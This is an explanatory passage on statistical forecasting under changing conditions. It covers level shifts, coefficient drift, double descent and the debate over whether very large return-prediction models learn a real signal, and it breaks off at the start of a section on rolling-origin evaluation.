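Changed conditions, or distribution shift, occur when the process that produces the data to be forecast differs from the one that produced the training data. The closure caused a level shift, in which average sales moved while the effects of price, season and advertising may have stayed the same. The relation between an input and the outcome can also change, for example if advertising stops attracting customers. Inputs can also move outside the range in the training data.

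In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) use "posterior drift" for a change in the link between inputs and outcome, which other researchers call "concept drift", and "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs alone. A level shift is a form of posterior drift by these definitions, but it deserves separate treatment because it tends to make forecasts miss in the same direction every time. By contrast, if the coefficient of a predictor with mean zero falls from 2 to 1, the forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

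A model that correctly captures how the inputs relate to the outcome loses little accuracy when new input values fall within the old range. Outside that range, the forecast depends on how the model extrapolates. If a shop that has always sold lamps for £20 to £30 raises the price to £40, a straight-line model forecasts sales by extending the old slope. A decision tree, which averages the outcomes of similar past cases, forecasts about the same sales as at £30. The shop cannot tell from its sales record which forecast is right, because it has never sold lamps at £40.

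Sometimes an input is entirely new. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied a hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. The old system stored heart rate as item 211, and the new one as item 220045. After the switch, a model trained on the old records received no values for item 211 and had never been trained on item 220045.

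### A predictor that may reverse

Whether to add a predictor depends partly on whether its coefficient might change. Take the same kind of candidate as in the earlier example, with variance 1 and a true coefficient b, and ignore estimation error for now. Leaving it out adds b² to the expected squared error, whether the coefficient stays at b or reverses to −b. Including it adds nothing as long as the coefficient stays at b. After a reversal, the forecast still uses b when the true coefficient is −b, so it misses by 2b times the predictor's value, which adds 4b² to the expected squared error.

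If the chance of a reversal is q, including the predictor adds 4b²q to the squared forecast error on average, and leaving it out adds b². The larger model is therefore worse on average when q exceeds 25%. With b = 3, leaving the predictor out always adds 9. Including it adds 3.6 on average if q is 10%, and 14.4 if q is 40%.

Estimation error lowers the break-even chance of a reversal. With the noise and the 48 observations of the earlier example, it adds about 2.1 whether or not the coefficient reverses, which reduces that threshold from 25% to about 19%. More data from the old conditions would raise the threshold back towards 25%, but never above it.

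A reversal is a severe change. If the effect instead disappears, including the predictor adds b² to the squared error after the change and leaving it out adds nothing, so the break-even chance of a change is 50%. If the coefficient keeps more than half its old size, the larger model still forecasts better after the change.

A forecaster can also hedge by using only a fraction of the coefficient, ideally 1 − 2q. When q is 0.25, using half the coefficient adds 0.75b², whereas using all of it or leaving the predictor out adds b². Shrinkage can therefore help even when there is no noise to overfit.

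Estimating q is difficult. Forecasters can't learn much about whether a coefficient will reverse from a record in which it never has, so they need some idea of why the predictor worked. Refitting also affects q, which is in effect the share of forecasts made after a reversal and before someone updates the model.

### Level shifts and forecast failure

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) ask why economic forecasts sometimes turn out far worse than a model's past performance suggested, which they call forecast failure. They list possible sources of error, including changes in the process being forecast, a wrong model, mismeasured data, estimation error and noise. They distinguish sources that make errors larger in both directions from those that push the average error away from zero. Clements and Hendry call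 unanticipated level shifts, which are of the second kind, "the key culprit".

Models that pull their forecasts towards a long-run average are especially vulnerable. Take a series with an average of 100, in which each month's expected distance from the average is 0.7 times the previous month's. Suppose the average drops to 80 when the series stands at 100. Without noise, the next months look like this:

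| Month after the shift | Actual value | Forecast of the old model | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 90.8 | 86.9 |

The old model's forecast is 6 too high every month. It moves 30% of the way to 100, while the series moves 30% of the way to 80, and 30% of that 20-point difference is 6. The error continues until someone re-estimates the model. The naive forecast also starts 6 too high, but its next errors are 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1, and they keep shrinking.

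The naive forecast recovers because the latest value already comes from the new process. Clements and Hendry point out that this value includes the effects of the shift and of any variable the forecaster left out, and that the forecast has no parameters to estimate. Their analysis covers series that grow over time, where the equivalent forecast repeats the latest change.

A naive forecast repeats the latest value, including its noise. In the lamp shop, where each month's noise is independent, its expected squared error is 288 while the level is stable, twice that of a long average. Once the closure is a month or more in the past, the naive forecast's error is still 288, compared with about 544 for the old average. The naive forecast is therefore better only if shifts are large or frequent enough to outweigh the extra noise. It does not help when a shift comes after the forecast, as the first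 row of the table shows.

Simple methods can also fail when conditions change. The historical average is as simple as the naive forecast but reacts far more slowly. Five months after a shift to a new level, an average that also covers the 50 months before the shift has moved only one-eleventh of the way there.

Forecasters can also make a complicated model adapt. *Seeing into the Future* describes intercept correction, which adds a recent forecast error to the new forecast to put it "back on track". In the table, the old model's error in month 1 was −6. Adding it to the month 2 forecast of 95.8 gives 89.8, which is exactly right. In real data, the correction would also add month 1's noise to the month 2 forecast.

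### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects a change can drop the oldest data, but a shorter record makes overfitting worse. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that combines the two problems. A model's error beyond that of the best possible forecast is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the error of the best model in the chosen class; estimation error, which rises with flexibility and falls as the training window gets longer; and the largest difference between present conditions and those in any period of the window. They also prove that, in the worst case, no fitting method can avoid error from such differences.

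Flexible models need longer windows to control estimation error, so they have to reach further back into conditions that may no longer hold. In one of the paper's examples, the true relation is a straight line plus a wave of height γ, and the slope of the line drifts by η each period. For a window of k periods, the terms of the bound add up to roughly

straight-line model: γ² + 1/k + kη

flexible model: 1/k^(2/3) + kη

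The formulas leave out constants, so for illustration we set them all to 1. With η = 0.0001, the best window for the straight line is 100 periods, which gives a total of γ² + 0.02. The best window for the flexible model is about 197 periods, which gives a total of 0.049, so the flexible model has the smaller bound only if γ² exceeds about 0.029. If drift is a hundred times slower, this threshold falls to about 0.006, and a much smaller wave justifies the flexible model.

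Capponi and colleagues tested the idea on the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. They compared a linear ridge regression fitted to the latest 64 months with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fitted to all the data since September 1987. The linear model did better in more than half of the industries during each of the period's three recessions. In several other years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a forest fitted to the latest 64 months beat the forest fitted to all the data in at least half of the industries.

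The recession result is weaker evidence for the tradeoff than it looks, because the two models differ in type as well as in how much history they use. In the 1990–91 recession, the data went back less than 64 months, so both models used the same history, and the linear model's lead can't have come from leaving out old data.

The paper's remedy is a procedure that repeatedly chooses the model and the window together, based on recent performance. The candidates included both simple and flexible models. The procedure raised the out-of-sample R², the fraction by which a method reduces squared error compared with always forecasting zero, to 0.049. That was 14% higher than the best alternative with a fixed window.

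### Return models with drifting coefficients

Coqueret and Laguerre studied drift in overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training observations. Their theory covers a regression with almost no penalty and uncorrelated predictors of variance 1. Let c be the number of predictors divided by the number of observations, B the sum of the squared new coefficients, and D the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. If the model omits no relevant predictors, the expected squared error beyond the noise in the new outcome is approximately

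σ²c/(1 − c) + D, if c is below 1

σ²/(c − 1) + D/c + (1 − 1/c)B, if c is above 1

If every coefficient reverses, D equals 4B. Leaving aside the noise terms, the added error of a model with c below 1 then rises from 0 to 4B, as in the reversal example. With c = 2 it rises from 0.5B to 2.5B, and with c = 50 it rises only from 0.98B to 1.06B, because a model with fifty times as many predictors as observations recovers very little of the old relation. Forecasting zero would add B both before and after the reversal.

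Drift looks worse when forecasts are judged by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility, than by squared error. Coqueret and Laguerre find that drift damages the Sharpe ratio more when the model is overparameterised and the signal is weak. Tiny forecasts in the wrong direction hardly affect squared error, but their small size doesn't protect the Sharpe ratio, which stays the same when all the positions are scaled up or down.

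The researchers then applied a known market-timing method, which invests in the US stock market in proportion to the forecast return. They turned 15 variables into 600 sine and cosine predictors, like those in the 1,000-predictor model described earlier. They used these predictors in a ridge regression fitted to only 12 months of data at a time. With one common setting and a light penalty, the average monthly return was 0.52% in 1975–1989 and 7.24% in 2005–2019.

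The next table compares this model with a ridge regression on the original 15 variables. The larger model has a setting that controls how sharply the sines and cosines respond to the variables, which the researchers chose based on its results in the previous 15 years.

| Average monthly return | 15 predictors, light penalty | 600 predictors, light penalty | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 600 predictors, heavy penalty |
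|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1989 | −49.32% | 0.84% | −0.35% | 0.49% |
| 2005–2019 | 21.01% | 12.11% | 10.38% | 6.33% |
| 1930–2019 | −5.87% | 6.51% | 6.40% | 5.75% |

With a light penalty, the smaller model was more dangerous. Both models had more predictors than observations, but the smaller one had only slightly more. The noise term in the formula is 4σ² for c = 15/12, compared with about 0.02σ² for c = 50. A heavy penalty removed most of the difference between the two models over the full period.

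The returns are extreme partly because the method doesn't limit the size of its positions. Coqueret and Laguerre note that the method's typical results imply a volatility of more than 100% a year. At that volatility, a 15-year average of monthly returns has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so luck may explain part of the gap between periods.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gap comes from drift. The researchers estimated the coefficients of the original variables over moving 15-year windows and found several breaks, the clearest in December 1982. But neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months, so the estimates would change gradually even if the true coefficients never did. The strategy earned much more on artificial returns "without posterior drift", but the researchers made these by rescaling the model's own fitted predictions and added no noise, so the improvement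 can't be attributed to the absence of drift alone.

### "Epistemic Compression"

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, claims more broadly that where the rules change over time, extra capacity makes a model less reliable and designers should build models that cannot represent much detail. The paper scores 15 fields on five questions, such as whether relations stay stable over time and whether there are enough data for the complexity of the problem. It predicts that a simple model will win in fields with high scores and a complex one in the rest. The prediction matched the declared winner in 13 of the 15 fields. Simple models won in eight of the ten changing fields, and complex models won in all five stable ones, which include protein structure and short-range weather forecasting.

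How Lukas picks winners undermines this result. In the stable fields, the model with the better out-of-sample performance wins, but in the changing fields a simple model can win because its score drops less from training, even if its later forecasts are worse.

The hospital comparison shows how a model that fits the past well can fail when conditions change. Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict deaths among intensive-care patients. Lukas compared them by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

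| Period | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.760 | 0.739 |

The network scored higher than the regression in both later periods, and its worst score was higher than the regression's worst. Lukas nevertheless judges the regression better, because the network's score fell by 0.194 between the training period and 2017–2019, while the regression's rose by 0.006. But a stable score doesn't show that a method forecasts well, since a coin toss would score 0.5 in every period.

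The fall from 0.954 reflects both overfitting and changed conditions. To separate them, we would need the network's score on patients from 2008–2014 whom Lukas had not used for training. If that score were 0.77, for example, overfitting would account for most of the fall and the later change for only 0.01. The comparison with the regression also doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because the regression used nine variables chosen by experts and the network used all the available numeric ones.

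In Lukas's table, the simple model scores better out of sample in six of the ten changing fields, ties in one and scores worse in three. These results lean towards simple models but are far from establishing a rule, especially since Lukas selected and scored the fields and calls the exercise exploratory.

The comparison on consumer loans is better evidence. Lukas trained the models on loans from 2011–2012 and tested them on later ones. A large neural network had a higher score in training than a logistic regression with eight variables, but the regression predicted defaults better on loans from 2015–2016. The reported figures imply an AUROC of at least 0.694 for the regression on those loans, against 0.681 for the network.

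### When the simple model is the fragile one

A small model can depend entirely on a relation that later stops holding. Suppose ten indicators all track consumer demand almost perfectly, and demand has a coefficient of 3 and a variance of 1. One model uses a single indicator and another uses the average of all ten. If the single indicator fails and reads zero from then on, the first model misses the whole effect of demand, which adds 9 to its expected squared error. The ten-indicator model misses a tenth of the effect, which adds 0.09.

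Results from Nestor and colleagues suggest that the choice of inputs mattered more than model simplicity when a record system changed in 2008, although Lukas cites them as having found that simple models are more robust. They predicted deaths in intensive care with four methods, from logistic regression to recurrent neural networks, and retrained the models every year on all earlier data. With the raw items as inputs, AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 after the change. When experts grouped the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate counted as heart rate, the largest fall was 0.06. They report that grouping made performance more consistent "regardless of model complexity".

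The researchers also used a standard statistical method to compress the raw data into 68 inputs, the same number as the experts' groups, and the models did worse than with the raw items. The smaller number of inputs therefore doesn't explain why the experts' groups helped. Among the models using raw items, only a neural network designed to handle missing values began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system.

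Large models can also keep their accuracy better over longer periods. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pre-trained neural networks on the records of a large patient population to predict each patient's next medical codes. They then fitted logistic regressions to the networks' summaries of each patient and compared these with logistic regressions fitted directly to indicators of past diagnoses, drugs and tests. The models based on the networks generally predicted better in both the training years and later ones. On tasks where performance declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% for models based on the better type of network and 7% for the direct regressions.

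The study contradicts the claim that extra capacity necessarily makes a model less reliable as conditions change. It doesn't show that the networks would stay accurate for longer than a model using a few variables chosen by experts, because the direct regressions, though simple in form, had a very large number of inputs.

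## When models with very many parameters forecast well

In the examples so far, adding parameters beyond some point made forecasts worse. Yet some of the best image and language models have far more parameters than training observations and fit their training data exactly. Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, contrasts these models with the advice in Box and Jenkins's classic time series textbook to use "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations". Kelly, a finance professor at Yale who also works for an investment firm, argues that this advice is also wrong for forecasting stock returns.

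### Double descent

The out-of-sample error of an unpenalised regression peaks when it has about as many coefficients as observations. It can then fall again as the forecaster adds more, which is the pattern called double descent. Both the peak and the second fall show up in a regression with only two observations and no intercept:

| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
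| Observation 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Only the coefficients 12 and −10 fit both observations. They are large because a change of 0.1 in a predictor has to account for a fall of 1 in the outcome. If the next values of the predictors are 1 and 0.8, the forecast is 12 − 8 = 4, twice the highest outcome so far.

With a third predictor, equal to 1 in the first observation and −1 in the second, infinitely many sets of three coefficients fit both observations, including 12, −10 and 0. The standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.73, 0.74 and 0.54. Its sum of squares is 1.4, compared with 244 for 12, −10 and 0. If the new predictor's next value is 0, the forecast is 1.3 instead of 4.

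Ridge regression approaches the smallest coefficients that fit the training data perfectly as its penalty shrinks towards zero, so researchers call this method "ridgeless" regression. Kelly explains that adding predictors creates more ways to fit the data perfectly, so the smallest coefficients that do so get smaller and the forecasts vary less.

The next table extends the earlier example, with 48 months and σ = 10, past the peak. The predictors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and they have no effect on the outcome. With p predictors, n observations and no intercept, the expected error on new outcomes is given by the earlier formula, σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), if p is below n − 1. If p is above n + 1, it is σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

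| Predictors | Expected error on new outcomes |
|---|---|
| 12 | 134 |
| 36 | 427 |
| 46 | 4,700 |
| 48 | infinite |
| 50 | 4,900 |
| 60 | 536 |
| 96 | 202 |
| 480 | 111 |
| 4,800 | 101 |

Increasing the number of predictors from 50 to 4,800 cuts the error by 98%, although there is nothing to learn. Forecasting zero every month would give an error of 100, and the large model gets close to that because its forecasts shrink towards zero.

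If the predictors do affect the outcome, this shrinkage has a cost. Let B be the sum of their squared true coefficients, so that forecasting zero adds B to the noise. With more predictors than observations, the ridgeless model recovers only a fraction n/p of B on average, which is 1% for 4,800 predictors. The noise it fits adds σ²n/(p − n − 1). The model therefore beats a forecast of zero only if

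B/σ² > p/(p − n − 1)

The right-hand side is always above 1, so the predictors must explain more than half of the variance of the outcome. If B is 400 and σ² is 100, a model with 96 predictors meets this condition. It adds about 302 to the noise, whereas forecasting zero would add 400. Laguerre (2026) notes in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that predictors rarely explain more than 5% of the variance of stock returns, which is far too little to meet the condition.

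### When a perfect fit does little harm

The condition above applies when the predictors are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A perfect fit can do much less harm when the signal lies in a few predictors that vary a lot and the rest vary little.

Suppose one predictor has a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 5, and another 4,800 have no effect and a variance of 0.001 each. The ridgeless model passes through all 48 observations. But a predictor that hardly varies needs a large coefficient to explain anything, so the smallest-coefficient solution uses the real predictor for most of what that predictor can explain. It gives the real predictor about 91% of its least-squares coefficient and spreads the remaining noise over the other 4,800. In a new month, the contributions of those 4,800 predictors mostly cancel out and add only about 1 to the expected squared error.

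The total error is about 103, compared with 102 for a regression on the real predictor alone and 125 for a forecast that ignores it. If the useless predictors each had a variance of 1, the error would be about 126, because the model would recover hardly any of the real effect.

A perfect fit to the training data does little harm to forecasts when the combinations of predictors that absorb the noise far outnumber the observations and together vary too little to distort the signal. Researchers call this benign overfitting. The useless predictors act like a mild ridge penalty, even though the forecaster hasn't set one. However, this depends on the signal lying in the predictors that vary most, which a forecaster can't count on.

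When the signal is weak, an explicit penalty is usually necessary. Laguerre compared forecasting zero with ridge regression on random features (random non-linear transformations of the original variables). With a penalty below a certain threshold, the regression could not forecast better than zero, however strong the signal was relative to the noise. Above that threshold, stronger signals required smaller penalties. If the true relation was spread evenly over all the patterns the features can represent, no penalty made the regression more accurate than forecasting zero.

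Laguerre proves that a model needs an even higher ratio of signal to noise to beat a forecast of zero when the relation it estimates drifts over time. If the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, the harm compared with stable conditions also grows with the number of features. Laguerre used the theory to set a minimum penalty for forecasts of the US stock market, and reports that the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets against the latest return. So the theory doesn't rule out large models for returns, but it gives little support to fitting them without a penalty.

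### Training one model on many series

A forecaster can also use more parameters by fitting one model to many series at once. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops with 48 months of sales each. A separate regression for each shop with 12 coefficients has four observations per coefficient, while a shared model with 4,800 coefficients has ten, because it uses all 48,000 observations. The shared model also has fewer coefficients than the separate regressions, which have 12,000 in total.

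Sharing introduces bias if the shops differ in ways the shared model can't represent. Say this adds 40 to the squared error of a small shared model and 8 to that of a large one, which has room for differences between types of shop. With the formulas from the section on fitting noise, and treating the shops' noise as independent, the errors are:

| Method | Total coefficients | In-sample error | Error on new outcomes |
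|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | 12,000 | 75 | 125 |
| Small shared model | 12 | 140 | 140 |
| Large shared model | 4,800 | 98 | 118 |

The large shared model fits the past worse than the separate regressions but forecasts better. Someone who compared only the in-sample errors would reject it, even though it doesn't show the usual sign of overfitting, a very close fit to the training data. If the bias were above 15, the separate regressions would forecast better.

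A neural network can serve as the shared model, and some networks trained this way have done well in forecasting competitions. TimesFM-3 applies this approach on a much larger scale. Its training data contain about 3,000 time points for each of its 330 million parameters, although many of those points are synthetic or closely related to one another.

Counting observations overstates the benefit of more data when series move together. If the noise in any two shops in the same month has a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 shops give an estimate of a shared effect, such as that of a national holiday, that is only about as precise as five independent shops would give.

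Pooling can nevertheless help with stock returns. *How Global is Predictability?* (2023), a working paper that AQR, Kelly's firm, summarises on its website, compared one model for stocks in many countries with a separate model for each country. The global model predicted returns better, even when the researchers estimated it without data from the country they were forecasting. By building on the global model, they also found a small local component.

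Forecasters of the overall US stock market have only one series, with about 1,200 monthly returns since 1926. The dispute described next began with the claim that very large models forecast well even on this series, and with only a year of training data.

### 12,000 predictors and 12 months

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They turned 15 variables (14 standard financial and economic indicators plus the previous month's market return) into as many as 12,000 sine and cosine predictors, like those of the 1,000-predictor model in the first section. Each month they fitted the model to the latest 12 months and invested in the market in proportion to the forecast return.

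They argue for using so many predictors because nobody knows the true relation between the variables and returns, and a large model can approximate it more closely than a small one. The forecasts also become less variable past the peak at 12 predictors. In their theory, the strategy's expected return and Sharpe ratio both rise steadily with the number of predictors. Kelly advises using "the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of predictors.

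The theory assumes that the smaller models leave out relevant predictors. In *Virtue of Complexity*, a seminar presentation at Seoul National University, 양 (2025) points out that when a model already includes every relevant predictor, the theoretical Sharpe ratio falls as complexity rises. The theory therefore does not justify adding predictors unrelated to returns.

The results for 1926–2020 were much as the theory predicted. Volatility rose sharply at about 12 predictors and then fell, and the annual Sharpe ratio rose with complexity to about 0.4. The strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that holding the market doesn't explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9, above the threshold of about 2 for significance at the 5% level. Kelly and co-workers have since reported similar patterns for international stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies.

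Twelve months of data is surprisingly little. Most of the 15 variables change slowly, and monthly returns are very noisy, so researchers had assumed that estimating a relation between the variables and returns takes decades of data.

### A weighted average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the result without any learning from the predictors. The ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window:

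forecast = w₁ × latest return + w₂ × the return before it + … + w₁₂ × the oldest return

w = z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹

Here w is the list of weights, z holds the current values of the 12,000 predictors, and Z holds their values in the 12 training months, with one row per month. The product z′Z′ measures how similar the current month is to each training month. The term (ZZ′)⁻¹ adjusts for how similar the training months are to one another, so that two nearly identical months don't count twice.

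For sines and cosines, this similarity depends only on the original 15 variables. With the setting Malamud and colleagues used, it is approximately exp(−2d²), where d² is the sum of the squared differences between the variables in the two months. The similarity is 0.82 when d² is 0.1, 0.37 when d² is 0.5, and 0.14 when d² is 1.

Ordinary regression forecasts are also weighted sums of past outcomes, so the formula is not a flaw in itself. With decades of data, the method would find earlier periods in which the variables had similar values and average the returns that followed. But when the variables change slowly and the window is only 12 months long, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one. Recent returns then get the largest weights, and the weights are positive on average, so the method becomes a momentum strategy, a bet that recent returns will continue. When the variables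 fluctuate more, the months become less similar and all the weights shrink, so the strategy also takes smaller positions in volatile times.

Nagel built a much simpler strategy along these lines. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the result by the average variance of the 15 variables over the same year. Using this strategy as a benchmark alongside the market reduced the 12,000-predictor model's alpha by about two-thirds and the alpha's t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9.

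This leaves open whether the large model found the momentum pattern in the data or would have produced it anyway. To find out, Nagel ran the model on altered data. In one test he replaced the return rₜ with

rₜ + ξₜ − 0.2ξₜ₋₁ − 0.2ξₜ₋₂

where each ξ is a random shock with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A positive shock raises this month's return and lowers the next two, so the artificial returns tend to reverse. A method that had detected momentum in the real data should at least stop betting on it here.

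In the other test, he kept the real returns and resampled the predictors. He modelled each of the 15 variables as a fraction of its previous value plus a shock, then rebuilt it after randomly flipping or keeping the sign of each month's shock. The rebuilt variables change as slowly as the originals and are volatile at the same times, but have lost most of their information about returns.

The next table shows the results of both tests for the 12,000-predictor model. The information ratio is the alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that market exposure doesn't explain.

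| Data | Information ratio | t-statistic of alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns and predictors | 0.255 | 2.4 |
| Artificial returns with reversals | −0.193 | −1.8 |
| Real returns, resampled predictors | 0.228 | 2.2 |

The model kept following momentum on the artificial returns and did worse than its exposure to the market would justify. The negative alpha just misses significance at the 5% level, and no method could reliably detect reversals of this size from 12 months of data. But if the model had simply found no pattern, its positions would not be expected to be consistently wrong. The results with resampled predictors are stronger evidence, because the model did almost as well without most of the information it was meant to use.

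Nagel concedes that the resampled variables may retain some information, since their volatility could help predict returns. The test therefore can't rule out every kind of learning, but it does show that the model's performance hardly depended on the direction in which interest rates, valuations and the other variables moved.

Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 months of data in the most favourable case, where all the relevant predictors are included and uncorrelated. With 12,000 predictors and the noise level that Malamud and colleagues assumed in their examples, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Without any noise it would still be only about 0.10, because 12 observations cover just 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the predictors can vary. The real predictors all come from 15 variables and are strongly related, so a signal could be easier to find than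 in this calculation. But the variables also change slowly, which makes a signal harder to find because a year of data captures even less of their variation.

### The last 12 months' average does as well

Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise with an intercept, which the original model lacked. They found double descent with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. But the model with a penalty of a billion, which practically reproduces the historical average over the same training window, had a lower squared error at every number of predictors they tried. With a 12-month window, that average is itself a simple momentum forecast.

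With 12,000 predictors and 12 months, the ridgeless model's squared error was about 1% higher than that of the average. The Sharpe ratios were close:

| Period | Ridgeless model | Average of the last 12 months | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

After 1974, both strategies did much worse than holding the market. Over the full period, the model's alpha was significant when the comparison included only the market, with a t-statistic of 3.2. The t-statistic fell to 1.5 when Guo and colleagues added the strategy based on the 12-month average.

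They also used a procedure that chose the penalty from the data each month, and in 48% of months it chose the largest one available. They read this as evidence that the predictors contain no signal, but the evidence is weak because the procedure compared penalties by their error in a single month, which makes the choice largely a matter of luck.

Their own test with altered predictors is more convincing. They replaced the predictors in each training window with those from a randomly chosen period but left the returns unchanged. Over 100 repetitions, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the original predictors.

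Without an intercept, a regression can capture the average return only through its other coefficients. Slow-moving predictors make this possible because they are almost constant over 12 months. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each predictor's average but still left out the intercept, the ridgeless model's Sharpe ratio for the full period fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

One of their results is more favourable to Malamud and colleagues. The returns of the original model without an intercept had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the 12-month average strategy, and the model's alpha after allowing for that strategy had a t-statistic of 1.9. The simple average therefore does not fully account for the original model, although the t-statistic falls short of the 5% significance level.

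### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that several critics' objections have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. According to 양's summary, they left out the intercept on purpose to stop the model from just following momentum. They point out that models with an intercept correlate strongly with momentum strategies. If so, the version that Guo and colleagues tested is closer to momentum than the one Malamud and colleagues proposed, which would fit the low correlation of 0.38. This argument works less well against the resampling test, because Nagel used the original version without an intercept.

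Kelly and Malamud ran their own test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real variables and were related to one another in the same way, but had no connection to returns. The model's success disappeared, which seems to contradict Nagel's result. Nagel attributes the difference to volatility, which was constant in Kelly and Malamud's predictors, so the model could still follow momentum but could no longer reduce its positions in volatile times. Both results make sense if the success depends on when the variables are volatile, not on the direction in which they move.

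Kelly and Malamud could accept that description and still claim success for the large model, because they call Nagel's simple strategy a distillation of it. As Guo and colleagues report the argument, Nagel designed the strategy after seeing what the large model did, so it wasn't an existing benchmark that an investor could have chosen beforehand. This is a fair objection to crediting the simple strategy with its high returns, but it doesn't show that the large model learned the strategy from its 12 months of data, which Nagel denies.

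On the artificial returns, they reply that a model naturally cannot find the pattern linking returns to the predictors when only the returns are changed. Nagel answers that the previous month's return is one of the 15 variables, so the information about reversals was available.

Another critic, Daniel Buncic, objected to how the original study averaged its results. The predictors depend on random numbers, so Malamud and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different draws, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each and averaged the ratios. Buncic averaged the forecasts first and then calculated one Sharpe ratio. When he made this change and added an intercept, simple models had higher Sharpe ratios than large ones.

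Kelly and Malamud answer that Buncic's "simple" forecast is really a large model, because it averages many small ones. If each of 1,000 models uses two predictors that no other model uses, their average uses 2,000. They add that the simple models do much worse on other measures, including the information ratio.

They are right if complexity means the number of predictors, but the averaged model is still simple when measured by effective degrees of freedom. Each regression on two predictors has two degrees of freedom, and averaging the fitted values also averages the degrees of freedom, so the combined forecast still has only two. The disagreement with Buncic is therefore partly about what "complex" means. If averaging small models works as well as fitting one large model, the benefit may come from the variety of predictors and the limited response to noise, and a perfect fit may be unnecessary.

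Álvaro Cartea and co-workers showed that errors in measuring the predictors can make the Sharpe ratio fall as complexity rises, and confirmed this by adding noise to the real predictors. Kelly and Malamud reply that enough added noise would ruin any model, and that in the real data the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity. Their reply is reasonable but limited, because Nagel attributes that rise to momentum.

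Their most ambitious argument is that poor forecasts can hide strong predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, calculate how much error a model should make just from fitting noise. They express this as a number L, relative to the noise variance, which depends only on the predictors and the fitting method. The share of variance that someone who knew the true relation could predict is then at least

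(R² + L)/(1 + L)

where R² is the model's out-of-sample result compared with forecasting zero. If L is 0.5 and there is nothing to predict, the model should have an R² of about −0.5, and the bound is zero. If its R² is only −0.2, the bound is 0.3/1.5 = 20%. The forecasts are still worse than zero, but they are better than fitted noise would be.

Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the variation in monthly US market returns is predictable, although their models' R² was negative. They cite 1–2% as the best machine-learning models have achieved. The bound assumes that the noise has a constant variance, which is doubtful for stock returns. If L is 0.5 and the noise variance is twice as high in the test period as in training, a model of unpredictable returns would have an R² of about −0.25, and the formula would give 17% predictability. Even if the 20% is right, investors can't use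 that predictability without a model that finds the signal.

Nagel, one of the critics, still expects that a well-regularised model with many predictors will often beat a small one that omits relevant variables, given enough data. For forecasts of individual stocks, the large models of Kelly and co-workers had higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12, as one would expect if they were learning. For the market as a whole, the 12-month window did best. Changing conditions might explain that, but so would the models acting as a momentum strategy that learns nothing from its predictors.

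The dispute does settle one point: if error falls as a model grows, that alone doesn't show that the model has found a signal. The 4,800-predictor regression came within 1% of the lowest possible error on pure noise. A rising Sharpe ratio doesn't show that a model has found a signal either, if the same model earns nearly as much from predictors stripped of most of their information.

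## Measuring whether an accuracy gain is real

A model can also have a lower error than its rival because the test dates happened to suit it. Suppose a shop owner forecasts monthly lamp sales, and exponential smoothing has a MASE of 0.95 while a neural network has 0.93. How confident the owner can be that the network will forecast better next year depends on which data the scores came from, how many forecasts they cover and how many other networks the owner tried first.

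### Forecasting from many past dates

The quickest test is to split the record once, into a training period and a test period. With a single series, this gives only one forecast for each horizon. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a level shift can then make a poor model beat a more suitable one. The result may also depend on the season, since a test on the Christmas rush alone is a poor guide to accuracy in spring.

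Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from many past dates. The origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. With 120 months of lamp sales, the owner could proceed like this:

1. Set aside the last 24 months and don't look at them.
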